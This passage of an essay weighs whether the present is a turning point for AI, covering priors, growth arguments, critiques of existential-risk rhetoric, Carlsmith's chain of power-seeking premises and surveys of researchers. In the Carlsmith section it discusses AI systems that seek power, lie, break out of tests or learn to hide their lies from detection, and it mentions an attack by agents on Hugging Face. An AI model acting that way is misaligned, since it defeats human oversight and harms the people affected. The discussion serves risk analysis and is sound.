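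This change has a large effect on the prior. Let N be the number of people alive now or still to come, in millions. If N is known to equal n, the self-sampling assumption gives a probability of 1/n of being among the million most influential. When N is uncertain, the prior is the average of these probabilities, weighted by how likely each population is:

Pr(among the top million) = Σ (1/n) × Pr(N = n) = E(1/N).

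The calculation should use E(1/N), the expected value of one divided by the population, rather than 1/E(N), which is one divided by the expected population. The two can be very different because E(N) depends mostly on the largest possible populations, while E(1/N) depends mostly on the smallest.

Mogensen gives the example of a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. We can assign the other 90% to MacAskill's figure of a trillion trillion people.

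| Future | Probability | N, in millions | Contribution to E(N) | Contribution to E(1/N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This generation is the last | 10% | 7,700 | 770 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Humanity settles the galaxy | 90% | 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10¹⁷ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

The correct method gives a prior of about 1 in 77,000, which is thirteen orders of magnitude higher than the mistaken method's figure of about one in a million trillion. It is also about 1,300 times higher than MacAskill's more cautious figure of one in a hundred million.

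A prior of 1 in 77,000 would still need a Bayes factor of about 8,600 to reach one in ten. The prior is so low mostly because it requires picking out a million people from within a single generation. If N counts generations instead, a 10% chance that this one is the last makes the prior at least 10%. But that result can mean little, because the last generation is automatically the most influential of those remaining, even if an asteroid that nobody could have stopped wipes it out.

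Mogensen's 10% also needs support. A prior should be set before considering the specific evidence, but anyone who puts the chance of imminent extinction that high has probably already considered nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or AI. MacAskill mentions that a typical mammal species lasts about half a million years, which is a more neutral starting point. With generations of 30 years, the chance that a given generation is the last is about 1 in 17,000, and the prior is about 1 in 130 million. This is far lower than Mogensen's figure but still almost ten orders of magnitude above one in a million trillion, so his correction matters even to someone who sees no special danger in the present.

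The reply raises the prior only through futures in which humanity soon dies out, so it does not help people who expect AI to bring about a permanent lock-in under which civilisation lasts for ages. If the population will be a trillion trillion, the prior remains one in a million trillion, as MacAskill said. The effect of an AI takeover depends on who counts as part of the population. If the AIs that replace humanity count, the future is long and the prior stays tiny, but if only humans count, the future is short and the prior is higher.

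Toby Ord has proposed using a Jeffreys prior, which does not treat every person as equally likely to be among the most influential. MacAskill replies that its results depend heavily on the choice of group, and that it would have implied that the most influential people had very probably already lived. He accepts that people early in history may have advantages, but he wants to count these as evidence rather than build them into the prior. Having more successors is only a small advantage, since the first person has only twice as many people after her as the median person.

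### Whether influence grows with knowledge

MacAskill's second argument is inductive and does not depend on the prior. He argues that people's influence has grown over time, mainly because they know more, and that knowledge will keep growing. He concludes that people in the future will probably be more influential than people now.

MacAskill asks what a well-educated European in 1600 could have done for the long-run future. That person believed that witches could summon storms and that straw produced mice, had never heard of most risks to humanity, and regarded slavery as natural. MacAskill thinks they would have done better to pass any spare money on to the present. The same is true, though less clearly, of someone in 1970, before scientists had described nuclear winter and before population ethics had become a serious field.

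People today may look just as ignorant to their successors. Nobody knows how AI will develop, how well civilisation would recover from a disaster, or how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. MacAskill expects the growth of knowledge to level off eventually, and at that point waiting would do more harm than good.

Mogensen points out that the inductive argument itself implies that the present is the most influential time so far. At least 100 billion people have already lived, so by the self-sampling assumption the prior probability of being among the million most influential people so far is at most 1 in 100,000. MacAskill gives little evidence that influence was already rising before the modern period, so the supposed trend rests largely on the improbable claim that the present is more influential than any earlier time.

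A donor also needs to compare spending with investing at the same date. Suppose a coin did one unit of good in 1600, whether spent directly or invested, and would do a hundred units today either way. The influence of direct spending has risen a hundredfold, but a donor today has no reason to prefer investing. Mogensen thinks MacAskill tracks only the returns to direct spending. He also finds the distinction between spending and investing unclear, because MacAskill counts time spent recruiting altruists as investment but seems to count changing a society's values as spending.

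The argument has a further weakness in the case of AI, because knowledge is useful only to people who can still act on it. If an irreversible change comes before those wiser people are born, they will understand the mistake better but be unable to correct it. The inductive argument is therefore a good reason to save resources only if one already doubts that such a change is near.

### Growth that cannot continue

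Holden Karnofsky supports his idea of a most important century with evidence that the present is unusual. In *This Can't Go On*, he observes that people think of economic growth of a few percent a year as normal because it has gone on for generations. But growth has sped up over the whole of history, is now close to its highest rate ever, and cannot continue at this rate for very long.

If the world economy kept growing at 2% a year, it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size in 8,200 years. Karnofsky (2021) explains in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* that this would mean several economies the size of today's for every atom available. Some readers objected that creativity might keep making life better without using more materials. Karnofsky doubts it could do so on this scale, since people would have to find more value in the arrangement of a single atom than the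 whole world now produces.

MacAskill considers rapid growth the strongest argument that the present is unusually influential. If some particular invention will decide the future, a civilisation that invents things quickly is more likely to come across it. He adds that anyone who sees even a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually high growth should see at least a 10% chance that it falls in the present 10,000-year period.

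But those 10,000 years contain a hundred centuries, so a 10% chance spread equally among them gives this century a 0.1% chance. If the decisive invention were certain to come during the 8,200 years that growth could last, each century would have a chance of about 1.2%. Both figures are far higher than one in a hundred million, but neither makes it likely that the turning point is now.

The argument singles out this century only if AI speeds up growth. At 30% a year, the economy would grow by the same amount in about 620 years instead of 8,200, so the remaining inventions would probably come much sooner. Karnofsky's case for this century therefore relies on something like the Sequence premise. If growth slows, as MacAskill thought it might because of falling population growth, humanity could take thousands of years to reach the same inventions. MacAskill also points out that rapid change makes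 long-term plans less reliable, which reduces the influence of people who care about the distant future.

A related argument is that the present is unusually influential because everyone lives on one planet. A single disaster could reach everybody, each person controls a larger share of all resources than anyone would in a galactic civilisation, and messages arrive almost at once. MacAskill thinks this should greatly raise the probability that the present is unusually influential, but not by enough to make it likely that the turning point is now. Living on a second planet would help people survive an asteroid strike, but strikes that might threaten humanity happen only about once in a hundred million years, and it would be little protection against a hostile superintelligence. People may also stay within the solar system for many thousands of years, where a message still takes only hours.

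Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth's observation that an exponential curve looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind from every point on it. Seeming to be at a critical point is therefore no evidence of being at one. This is a good objection to arguments based only on a steep graph, but it does not affect Karnofsky's calculation, which relies on a limit that stays in the same place wherever the observer is on the curve.

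### Why MacAskill changed his view

About five years after the paper, MacAskill told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he now took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, followed by an intelligence explosion. His base-rate argument had taken the "outside view", which relies on base rates and long-run trends. He contrasted this with the "inside view", in which forecasters try to understand the mechanism at work, even when it implies that a familiar trend will break.

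Early in 2020, for example, most long-run trends suggested an ordinary year, but anyone who took the exponential growth in coronavirus cases seriously could see that it would be unusual. MacAskill had been informally comparing the two approaches since he first wrote about the question. He thought people using the inside view had better predicted the pandemic, the arrival of vaccines, solar power and progress in AI. He wished he had kept a formal record, and he acknowledged that superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction, did not share many of his new views.

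The record is selective, since MacAskill chose the cases afterwards and looked mainly at people in his own circle. It also consists of forecasts that could be checked within a few years. Someone who predicts AI's capabilities well may still misjudge how much AI will matter in a thousand years, just as Kokotajlo predicted the technology of the early 2020s better than its social effects. MacAskill's test therefore supports an early arrival of AGI much more than the claim that AGI will settle the long-run future.

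He also gave a reason for singling out the coming decade that does not depend on anybody's record. Spending on AI is going from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. If spending started at 1% of the economy and doubled every year relative to it, it would exceed the whole economy within seven years. Progress that depends on rapid growth in spending must therefore come soon or slow down. This is Karnofsky's argument applied to a period of a few years, and it answers MacAskill's own complaint that nothing distinguishes the present from the next few centuries. But it does not show that the extra spending will be enough to reach AGI. If it is not enough, the chance of reaching AGI in any given year will fall once spending levels off.

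### Whether people can recognise a turning point

The philosopher Arthur Danto argued in 1965 that nobody can know the historical significance of an event while it is happening. He imagined an "ideal chronicler" who knows everything that has happened so far and can analyse it perfectly. Even this chronicler would miss descriptions that depend on later events. Nobody in 1618, for example, could have reported that the Thirty Years' War had begun. "Turning point" is such a description, because whether a period settles the future depends on what comes after it.

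Scientific American (2019) reports that Duncan Watts, a computational social scientist, had long wanted to test this idea when the historian Matthew Connelly suggested using declassified American diplomatic cables. In *Predicting history* (2019), Risi, Sharma and colleagues, including Watts and Connelly, examined almost two million cables from 1973 to 1979. Decades later, State Department historians chose 1,723 of them, or 0.09%, for the official record of American foreign policy.

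The researchers estimated how important each cable had seemed at the time from 22 details recorded with it, such as its secrecy and whether its author had marked it for the president's attention. As a stand-in for Danto's chronicler, they built a machine-learning model that used the full text of the cables and was trained on the historians' choices for 1973 to 1978. They tested both methods on the cables from 1979, 168 of which the historians had chosen.

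| Result for 1979 | Importance at the time | Machine-learning model |
|---|---|---|
| Cables predicted to be historic | 770 | 200 |
| Correct predictions | 17 | 27 |
| Historic cables missed | 151 | 141 |
| Share of predictions that were correct | 2% | 14% |

Both methods did far better than chance, since only about 0.05% of that year's cables were historic. The markings also separated the historic cables well from an equal number of ordinary ones. But ordinary events vastly outnumber historic ones, so even a fairly good judge will flag many more ordinary events than historic ones. Risi and colleagues concluded that Danto was largely right, although some prediction is possible.

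Later historians' choices are an imperfect measure of significance. The historians did not read every cable and had no reason to include several about the same event. Of the model's 173 false alarms, 83 concerned the same subjects as cables it had correctly identified. Historians' interests also change. The model gave one of its lowest scores to a historic cable about the department's policy against hiring gay people, which looked like routine administration in 1979 but now seems part of the history of gay rights.

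People at the time did much better with the largest events. Of the ten cables with the highest scores for importance at the time, eight were about matters such as the Iranian Revolution, a nuclear arms treaty and the Vietnamese invasion of Cambodia. AI in 2026 is more like these events than like the overlooked memo about hiring, because hardly anyone disputes that it is important. It is still unclear whether AI is as important as people claim, and the diplomats overrated the importance of cables far more often than they underrated it.

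The results give a Bayes factor of about 43, meaning that a historic cable was about 43 times as likely as an ordinary one to get a high score for importance at the time. Evidence of that strength would raise a prior of one in ten to 83%, but a prior of one in a hundred million only to about one in 2.3 million. The long-run future is surely harder to judge than the contents of a diplomatic archive, so the real factor for claims about AI may be much smaller. Still, people who agree about the evidence can disagree completely about Timing if they start from different priors.

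Danto's argument rules out certainty about later significance, but people can still predict it where they understand the mechanism. A doctor can call a dose of poison lethal before the patient dies. Similarly, someone who could show that an AI system was about to escape human control permanently would not need historians to confirm that the escape mattered. But nobody understands the mechanisms of a transition to superintelligence nearly as well as doctors understand poisons.

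People might also pass a turning point without noticing. In 2026 Bostrom compared the singularity to falling into a black hole. The Week quotes him describing someone who crosses the event horizon, beyond which nothing can return, while "everything still seems the same as before". He saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement in current AI systems but thought those systems could not yet keep learning.

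The comparison to an event horizon explains why an ordinary-looking day is poor evidence that no turning point has come, though it is not evidence that one has. Physicists can calculate where an event horizon lies from the black hole's mass, but nobody has a similar formula for AI.

A turning point that looks like ordinary life is also hard to test for. Fortune (2026) observes that if the singularity is gradual, as Altman describes it, people could take each new capability as another sign that it has begun. Such advances provide little support for the claim if an uneventful year does not count against it. Proponents could fix this by saying beforehand what they would accept as evidence against an early crossing. One candidate is a lasting slowdown in AI progress once spending stops growing. MacAskill's argument about investment implies that such a slowdown would make AGI less likely in any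 given year.

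## Turning-point claims as religious narrative and as political argument

A belief in a turning point starts to look like prophecy if nothing that happens could count against it. *Big bang, low bar* quotes critics in a 2023 Washington Post article who thought that claims of existential risk from AI "sound closer to a religion than research". Other critics see such claims as a bid for power, or complain that they make AI development look inevitable. They object mainly to the kairos framing, and most say little about the forecasts themselves.

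### Upheaval followed by a new world

In *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci (2008) compared popular science books about robotics and AI with early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. He found that in both, people feel alienated from the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to receive purified bodies to live in it. His main examples are Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Geraci and Robinson explain that these writers separate mind from body like software from hardware, and resent the body because it learns slowly and dies. They expect people to escape it by copying their minds into machines. According to an essay from the Social Science Research Council, a period of upheaval has to come before the new Eden in such stories.

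The narrative criticism can be set out as an argument:

1. Claims that AI will bring a turning point have the same plot as religious apocalypses.
2. Many people find that plot convincing whether or not the evidence supports it.
3. People's conviction that a turning point is coming is therefore poor evidence that it is.

The first premise fits Kurzweil well. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports that he has called the singularity our "destiny". He answered "Not yet" when he was asked in a documentary whether God exists.

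The religious reading fits some people's claims less well than others'. An excerpt in ThePrint from the book *Futures of Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes eschatological stories, about the end of times, from apocalyptic ones, in which the end leads to a better world. By this test Geoffrey Hinton's warnings are eschatological at most, since he promises no redemption. Sam Altman, who expects a "hugely positive" singularity, comes closer to the apocalyptic pattern.

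The Window premise is a more important difference. In most ancient apocalypses God has already fixed the outcome, and believers can only stay faithful until it arrives. People who accept Window think they can change the outcome, which makes them more like Jonah, who told the people of Nineveh that their city would fall in forty days. They repented, and God spared it. The story also illustrates a difficulty for anyone who gives such a warning, because if people act on it and prevent the disaster, the warning looks false afterwards.

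The literary critic Frank Kermode offered a more general explanation of these stories' appeal. In *The Sense of an Ending* (1967), he observed that people hear a clock's identical sounds as "tick" and "tock". Calling the second sound "tock" makes it an ending and gives the interval between the two sounds a shape. Kermode used the word *kairos* for a moment that takes its meaning from an expected end. He thought people imagine an end to history because they live in the middle of it and want their own time to make sense. He noted that a failed prediction rarely discredits the belief behind it, since believers can recalculate the date.

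Fisher and Severini found an early case of this kind of prediction. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams applied the doubling rate of coal extraction to technology and then to thought. He predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Kurzweil later based a similar prediction on microchips and set the date at 2045.

Kermode's account explains why people might accept weak evidence for a kairos, but the expected end may still be real, as it is for soldiers who see the morning in the light of a ceasefire due at noon. The origin of a belief does not settle its truth. The chemist August Kekulé said that he had thought of the ring structure of benzene while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail, and chemists accepted the structure because it explained their experiments. This reply supports only claims that have independent evidence. METR's measurements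 at Anthropic do not depend on whether anyone finds the idea of an apocalypse appealing, though a mere feeling that history is about to change may rest on little more than that appeal.

### Who gains authority from a decisive moment

James O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, makes the political criticism. He argues that heads of AI companies warn of a catastrophe while racing to build the technology that might cause it, and so make themselves "humanity's reluctant guardians". His argument has roughly these steps:

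1. The people who build AI announce that a decisive and dangerous moment is near.
2. Officials and citizens who believe them conclude that only the builders understand the danger and that public debate is too slow.
3. The builders therefore gain money, authority and freedom from regulation.

If this is right, listeners should treat such announcements as claims by people with a stake in the matter, and be especially suspicious of any remedy that leaves those people in charge. This would not show that the turning point is far off.

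O'Sullivan's best example is the attempt by OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned. O'Sullivan concludes that profit mattered more than saving humanity. That is a fair reading, but the example counts against the idea that the companies' power comes from their rhetoric, because the board responsible for OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity lost to people who had money and staff. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, similarly attribute the influence of technology executives to their existing power and resources. They point out that tobacco and energy executives also dominated debates about their industries, while playing down the risks.

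Kayser-Bril (2026) sees this contrast as a sign of a new strategy in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. American cigarette companies met in December 1953 and decided to respond to the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. AI companies, he argues, talk about future catastrophes instead, so that discrimination and deepfakes seem minor. He notes that none of the executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 observed one. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the industry leaders' warning of extinction, and a few months later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

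This sequence does not show that the warning caused the weakening. Kayser-Bril himself doubts there was a secret plan and thinks executives more likely noticed how well the story worked. Such a plan would also be risky, because legislators might take the warning literally, as Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar did with their bill to pause advanced AI development.

Critics also disagree about what the companies want. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who suspects some executives of exaggerating the danger to get regulation that would protect a few approved companies from start-ups. O'Sullivan thinks the same warnings help companies avoid regulation. Both could be right if a law burdens start-ups and spares large companies, so the suspicion has to be tested against each proposed law.

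Many people who warn about AI have no stake in an AI company. Swoboda and colleagues note that academics, politicians and members of civil society signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and that Hinton left Google mainly so he could criticise it freely. Some people who doubt the warnings have interests too. Nick Clegg, then a Meta executive, argued that AI's current problems deserved full attention and doubted the more futuristic predictions.

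Listeners can give less weight to testimony from people with a stake in the claim without ignoring it. Suppose an executive has a 90% chance of announcing a decisive moment if one is near and a 60% chance if it is not. The announcement then has a Bayes factor of only 1.5. If a researcher has a 10% chance of giving up a good job to issue the same warning if the moment is near, and a 1% chance if it is not, the factor is 10. But several such warnings do not each contribute a factor of 10 if the researchers all rely on the same arguments. O'Sullivan adds that money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through calculation, has shaped what academics study and what officials hear, so people independent of AI companies are not necessarily free of other influences.

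Scholars with no financial motive can also create urgency. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, selected from 233 search results in September 2024. Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, investment or politics that AI depends on. Most treated AI as an independent agent whose abilities grow on their own. Bareis and colleagues argue that the idea of AGI appearing suddenly suggests "a limited kairos window of action", whatever the writer intends. They conclude that existential risks from AI are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible futures that policymakers should prioritise.

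The review found a real omission but did not show that the futures are implausible. Papers that ignore the supply of chips cannot establish whether AGI will come soon. Economists have since modelled the constraint from computing power in some detail. The review also covered only two academic journal databases, while much of the threshold argument appeared in books and blogs. Its account of American politics is doubtful too. Bareis and colleagues write that Vice President JD Vance's ties with investors such as Andreessen helped move concern about existential risk to the centre of US policy. But Andreessen is one of the best-known opponents of that concern, and President Trump rejected a slowdown in 2026.

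### Whether one risk crowds out another

A related complaint is that talk of future catastrophe distracts people from harm that AI already does. O'Sullivan's examples include warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm dictates, and content moderators traumatised by the material they have to watch. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made the same complaint.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from media articles. Its first premise is that discussion of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, makes technology executives more dominant, leads companies to steer debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. Its second premise is that these effects distract from present harm. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it takes attention from anything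 else.

Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a better explanation for this than fear of extinction. California's governor signed several laws on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the evidence for distraction is weak, though they accept that there are some trade-offs. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, but readers can check the examples.

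Both sides cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Swoboda and colleagues point out that it covered bias, fraud and job losses. O'Sullivan replies, in effect, that its most forceful obligations applied to large, highly capable models. Both descriptions can be true, because an order can address many harms but impose strict duties for only a few.

To show that alarm about extinction distracts from AI's present harms, a critic needs to compare what happened with what would have happened without the alarm. Suppose a legislature would have held ten hearings on AI, all about present harms. If the alarm leads it to hold fifteen, with five on extinction, present harms still get ten. If the total stays at ten and five are on extinction, present harms get only five. Both cases include five hearings on extinction, so counting those hearings can't show whether present harms lost time.

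Researchers can use experiments to make this comparison for public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about existential risks, others headlines about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. All then rated AI's risks and benefits.

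The existential headlines raised people's estimates of AI's ability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third experiments. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which remained higher than concern about existential ones. The strongest sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and the third experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such effect.

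This is good evidence that a few headlines do not make people forget about bias or misinformation. But as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, it does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Years of news coverage might also affect people differently from five headlines.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Extinction would therefore be a poor subject for a company trying to capture the public's attention. The result is also discouraging for campaigners who want the public to press for action before a threshold is reached.

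In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, Angela Müller and Spielkamp object to a method of setting priorities. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but argue that if someone multiplies even a small probability of extinction by an enormous number of future people, the product outweighs any harm to people alive now. Work on present risks and work on future risks could in theory support each other, but this calculation would always put extinction first.

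This objection applies to expected-loss arguments that count all those future people. A threshold argument need not count them, because an irreversible catastrophe within a few years would threaten the eight billion people already alive. It still needs a way to rank that catastrophe against present harms. Müller and Spielkamp are right that arithmetic alone cannot provide such a ranking for people who think violations of rights cannot be offset by benefits elsewhere.

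### Whether thresholds make AI look inevitable

The determinism criticism concerns the effect of describing AI's development as a series of steps:

1. A sequence of thresholds makes AI's development look like something that happens to people rather than something they do.
2. Companies and governments that consider AGI inevitable race to build it first.
3. Their belief therefore helps to bring about what they thought inevitable.

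O'Sullivan calls this process "the manufacture of inevitability". Investors put money into AGI because it seems near, researchers follow the money, and other kinds of AI go unfunded. He thinks the vocabulary contributes, since calling alignment the central problem, for example, assumes that superhuman AI will exist and that the difficulty is technical rather than political. He also complains that, since the mid-twentieth century, experts have promised that human-level AI is no more than a couple of decades away. Some predictions have kept their original dates, however, and those that Vinge and Kurzweil gave can still turn out right or wrong.

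Fisher and Severini examine where the belief in inevitability comes from. They argue that disputes over whether AGI will transform society depend more on philosophies of technological change than on technical facts. They call people who expect this "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". Strong transformationalists, such as Kurzweil, think the transformation is certain, while weak ones, such as Nick Bostrom, think it is likely. Weak sceptics make their own long-range predictions, while strong sceptics doubt that anyone can make such predictions.

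According to Fisher and Severini, everyone in the dispute has to answer three questions, openly or not. Can people build an intelligence that is not biological, and would they recognise it? How much of history should a forecaster extrapolate from? Will innovation outpace the bottlenecks that slow it, keep up with them or fall behind?

Their evidence is a close reading of writers on both sides, together with published economics. They collected no new data. The reading is most persuasive on a long quarrel between Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis, who supplied much of Kurzweil's data. Kurzweil sees exponential growth, and Modis sees the middle of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. The data alone can hardly settle such a quarrel, as this invented example of a quantity that starts at 1 shows:

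| Time, in initial doubling periods | Exponential growth | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 891 |

The curves differ by only 3% after five periods but by a factor of nine after thirteen. Sceptics can also misjudge the ceiling. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%. Fisher and Severini put American internet use at about 92%.

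But Fisher and Severini go too far when they say that anyone who expects AGI soon must argue that technology will keep growing exponentially. In the example, both curves reach a threshold of 100 in just under seven periods, though the S-curve never reaches one of 2,000. A forecaster therefore needs to show only that the ceiling is above the threshold. Fisher and Severini's question about genuine intelligence matters even less, since agents attacked Hugging Face while that question was still unsettled.

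The paper also dates from January 2025, before the best evidence on the third question appeared. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. Economists are now trying to measure whether AI can overcome such diminishing returns, and METR has measured the speedup in one company's progress. The results are uncertain, but more measurements could change them, which would not be true if the dispute were purely philosophical. Fisher and Severini's point holds better for predictions about the world after AGI, for which nobody has measurements.

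Vinge noted in 1993 that the desire to be first could drive people to build superintelligence. Whether changing developers' beliefs would stop such a race depends on what they stand to gain. Suppose two developers each gain 5 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gains nothing. Each developer then does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that the other will race is below one in three. If both believe a race is inevitable, they will race, although both would gain more if neither did. In this case the critics are right, and reassurance could be enough to prevent the race.

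Now suppose that a developer that races alone gains 6. Each developer then does better by racing, whatever it believes the other will do. Talk of inevitability does no harm in this case, because the incentives would produce a race anyway. Only an agreement that the developers can enforce would prevent the race.

People who accept the Window premise, such as Alexandr Wang, already deny that the outcome is inevitable. Critics of existential-risk warnings sometimes go further and argue that people will have several chances to stop a dangerous superintelligence. They could decide not to build it, keep it away from weapons, avoid fully automating the economy, or switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues think only the choices made before a superintelligence exists are promising, because it might persuade or outwit anyone who tried to stop it later. If they are right, rejecting determinism makes it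 more urgent to act before the threshold.

### Effects on the five premises

None of these criticisms refutes the claims about irreversibility or the threshold. An AI that enforced a constitution would be just as hard to remove even if the first person to warn about it got their fear of the future from the Book of Revelation. Similarly, what a capable system can do to the world does not depend on who profits from announcing a turning point.

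The criticisms apply to Sequence only if it means that development will continue whatever people do. If it means that AI speeds up AI research, it depends on measurements that most of the critics do not discuss. The criticisms also weaken one kind of evidence for Timing, the confidence of people who say the moment has come. Readers who relied mainly on statements by Altman or Wang should become less sure that a threshold is near, but those who relied on METR's measurements have less reason to change their minds.

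The political criticism adds most to Window. It raises the question of who should act, though it leaves open whether the time to act is limited. A government or company that gains emergency powers to prevent a catastrophe might keep them, and advanced AI could help it do so. O'Sullivan's fear of concentrated power can therefore be a threshold argument itself, with the companies as the danger.

His remedies overlap with those of the people he criticises. He suggests citizens' assemblies and public ownership of some computing power, but also requiring developers to show that their systems are safe before deployment, and international limits on the most dangerous research. Someone who accepts all five premises could support all of these.

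## How probabilities of AI catastrophe are estimated

Researchers have estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that would lead to one, by asking experts, and by using methods from engineering. Individual estimates range from near zero to near certainty, partly because people are estimating different events.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that by 2070 AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by seeking power that nobody meant them to have. His estimate covers systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, persuasion or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would achieve. He used a chain of premises, and the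 probability he gave each one assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would seek power are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
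| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith thought he should add a percentage point or two for catastrophes in which one of his premises is false, for example because someone deploys a dangerous system by accident. The figure leaves out disasters in which AI gives the wrong people power, such as a permanent dictatorship. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

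Someone impressed by recent progress might raise the first premise from 65% to 95%, but that change alone would raise the product only to about 7.5%. Even certainty about the first premise would raise it only to 7.9%, so Carlsmith's revision must also reflect greater worry about another premise, or about catastrophes outside the chain. Raising both of the 40% figures to 60% instead would give 11.6%. This estimate is therefore less sensitive to evidence that AI has become more capable than to evidence about how hard it is to control.

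Carlsmith expected some of that news to come from what he called warning shots, in which early systems lie to people, break out of test environments or gain access they should not have. The attack on Hugging Face fits this description. Such an incident can raise the probability of his third premise, because it is evidence that safe systems are hard to build, but it can also lower the probability of the fourth, because it gives people a chance to respond before the damage reaches a trillion dollars. He warned that the response might be superficial. If developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect.

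### Problems with multiplying

People may underestimate how much their views would change if the earlier premises turned out to be true. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is hard to control, and two premises each have a 90% chance of being true if AI is hard to control and a 10% chance if it isn't. Each premise then has a 50% chance of being true overall. But anyone who learns that the first is true should conclude that AI is probably hard to control, and raise the probability of the second to 82%. The chance that both are true is therefore 41%, not the 25% that comes from multiplying 50% by 50%.

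Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, which is the correct way to handle such connections. He may not have raised the later ones enough, which he lists as a possible bias in his method.

The number of steps can also bias the result, because people are reluctant to call anything almost certain. Someone who never gives any step more than 90% can give a six-step argument a probability of at most 53%, and a twelve-step version at most 28%. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. However, a single-step estimate has the opposite weakness, since it can hide how many things have to go wrong.

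As a check, Carlsmith regrouped his argument's six premises into three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 4.6%. He admitted that this was a weak test because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

He also thought the figure might be too high, because detailed visions of the future usually turn out to be wrong and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from roughly 1% to 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

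Because the range is so wide, the calculation is more useful for finding where people disagree than for settling who is right. Two people with estimates of 1% and 20% can go through the premises to see whether they disagree about when capable systems will arrive, how hard it is to make them safe, or whether people would recover from a trillion-dollar failure.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Asking many experts reduces the influence of any one person's mood. Katja Grace has led four large surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' methods *FAQ*. One question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in 2023 the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2% among the 1,321 people who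 received this version of the question.

AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey of researchers in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading conferences and journals. About 10% responded, and 1,580 respondents remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. The median answer to the question about extinction or disempowerment was now 10%, and the mean was 18.3%.

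The median doubled, but opinion probably moved much less, since the mean rose by only two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, and across three versions of the question only 51% of respondents gave 10% or more. If that share had been 49%, the median would have been below 10%.

The researchers' estimates are also easy to misreport. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, but the survey question also covers futures in which people survive but are disempowered.

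A survey with a 10% response rate could mislead if worried researchers are more likely to reply. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the steps they took to limit and measure such bias in the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The organisers of the latest round think it probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues it sampled.

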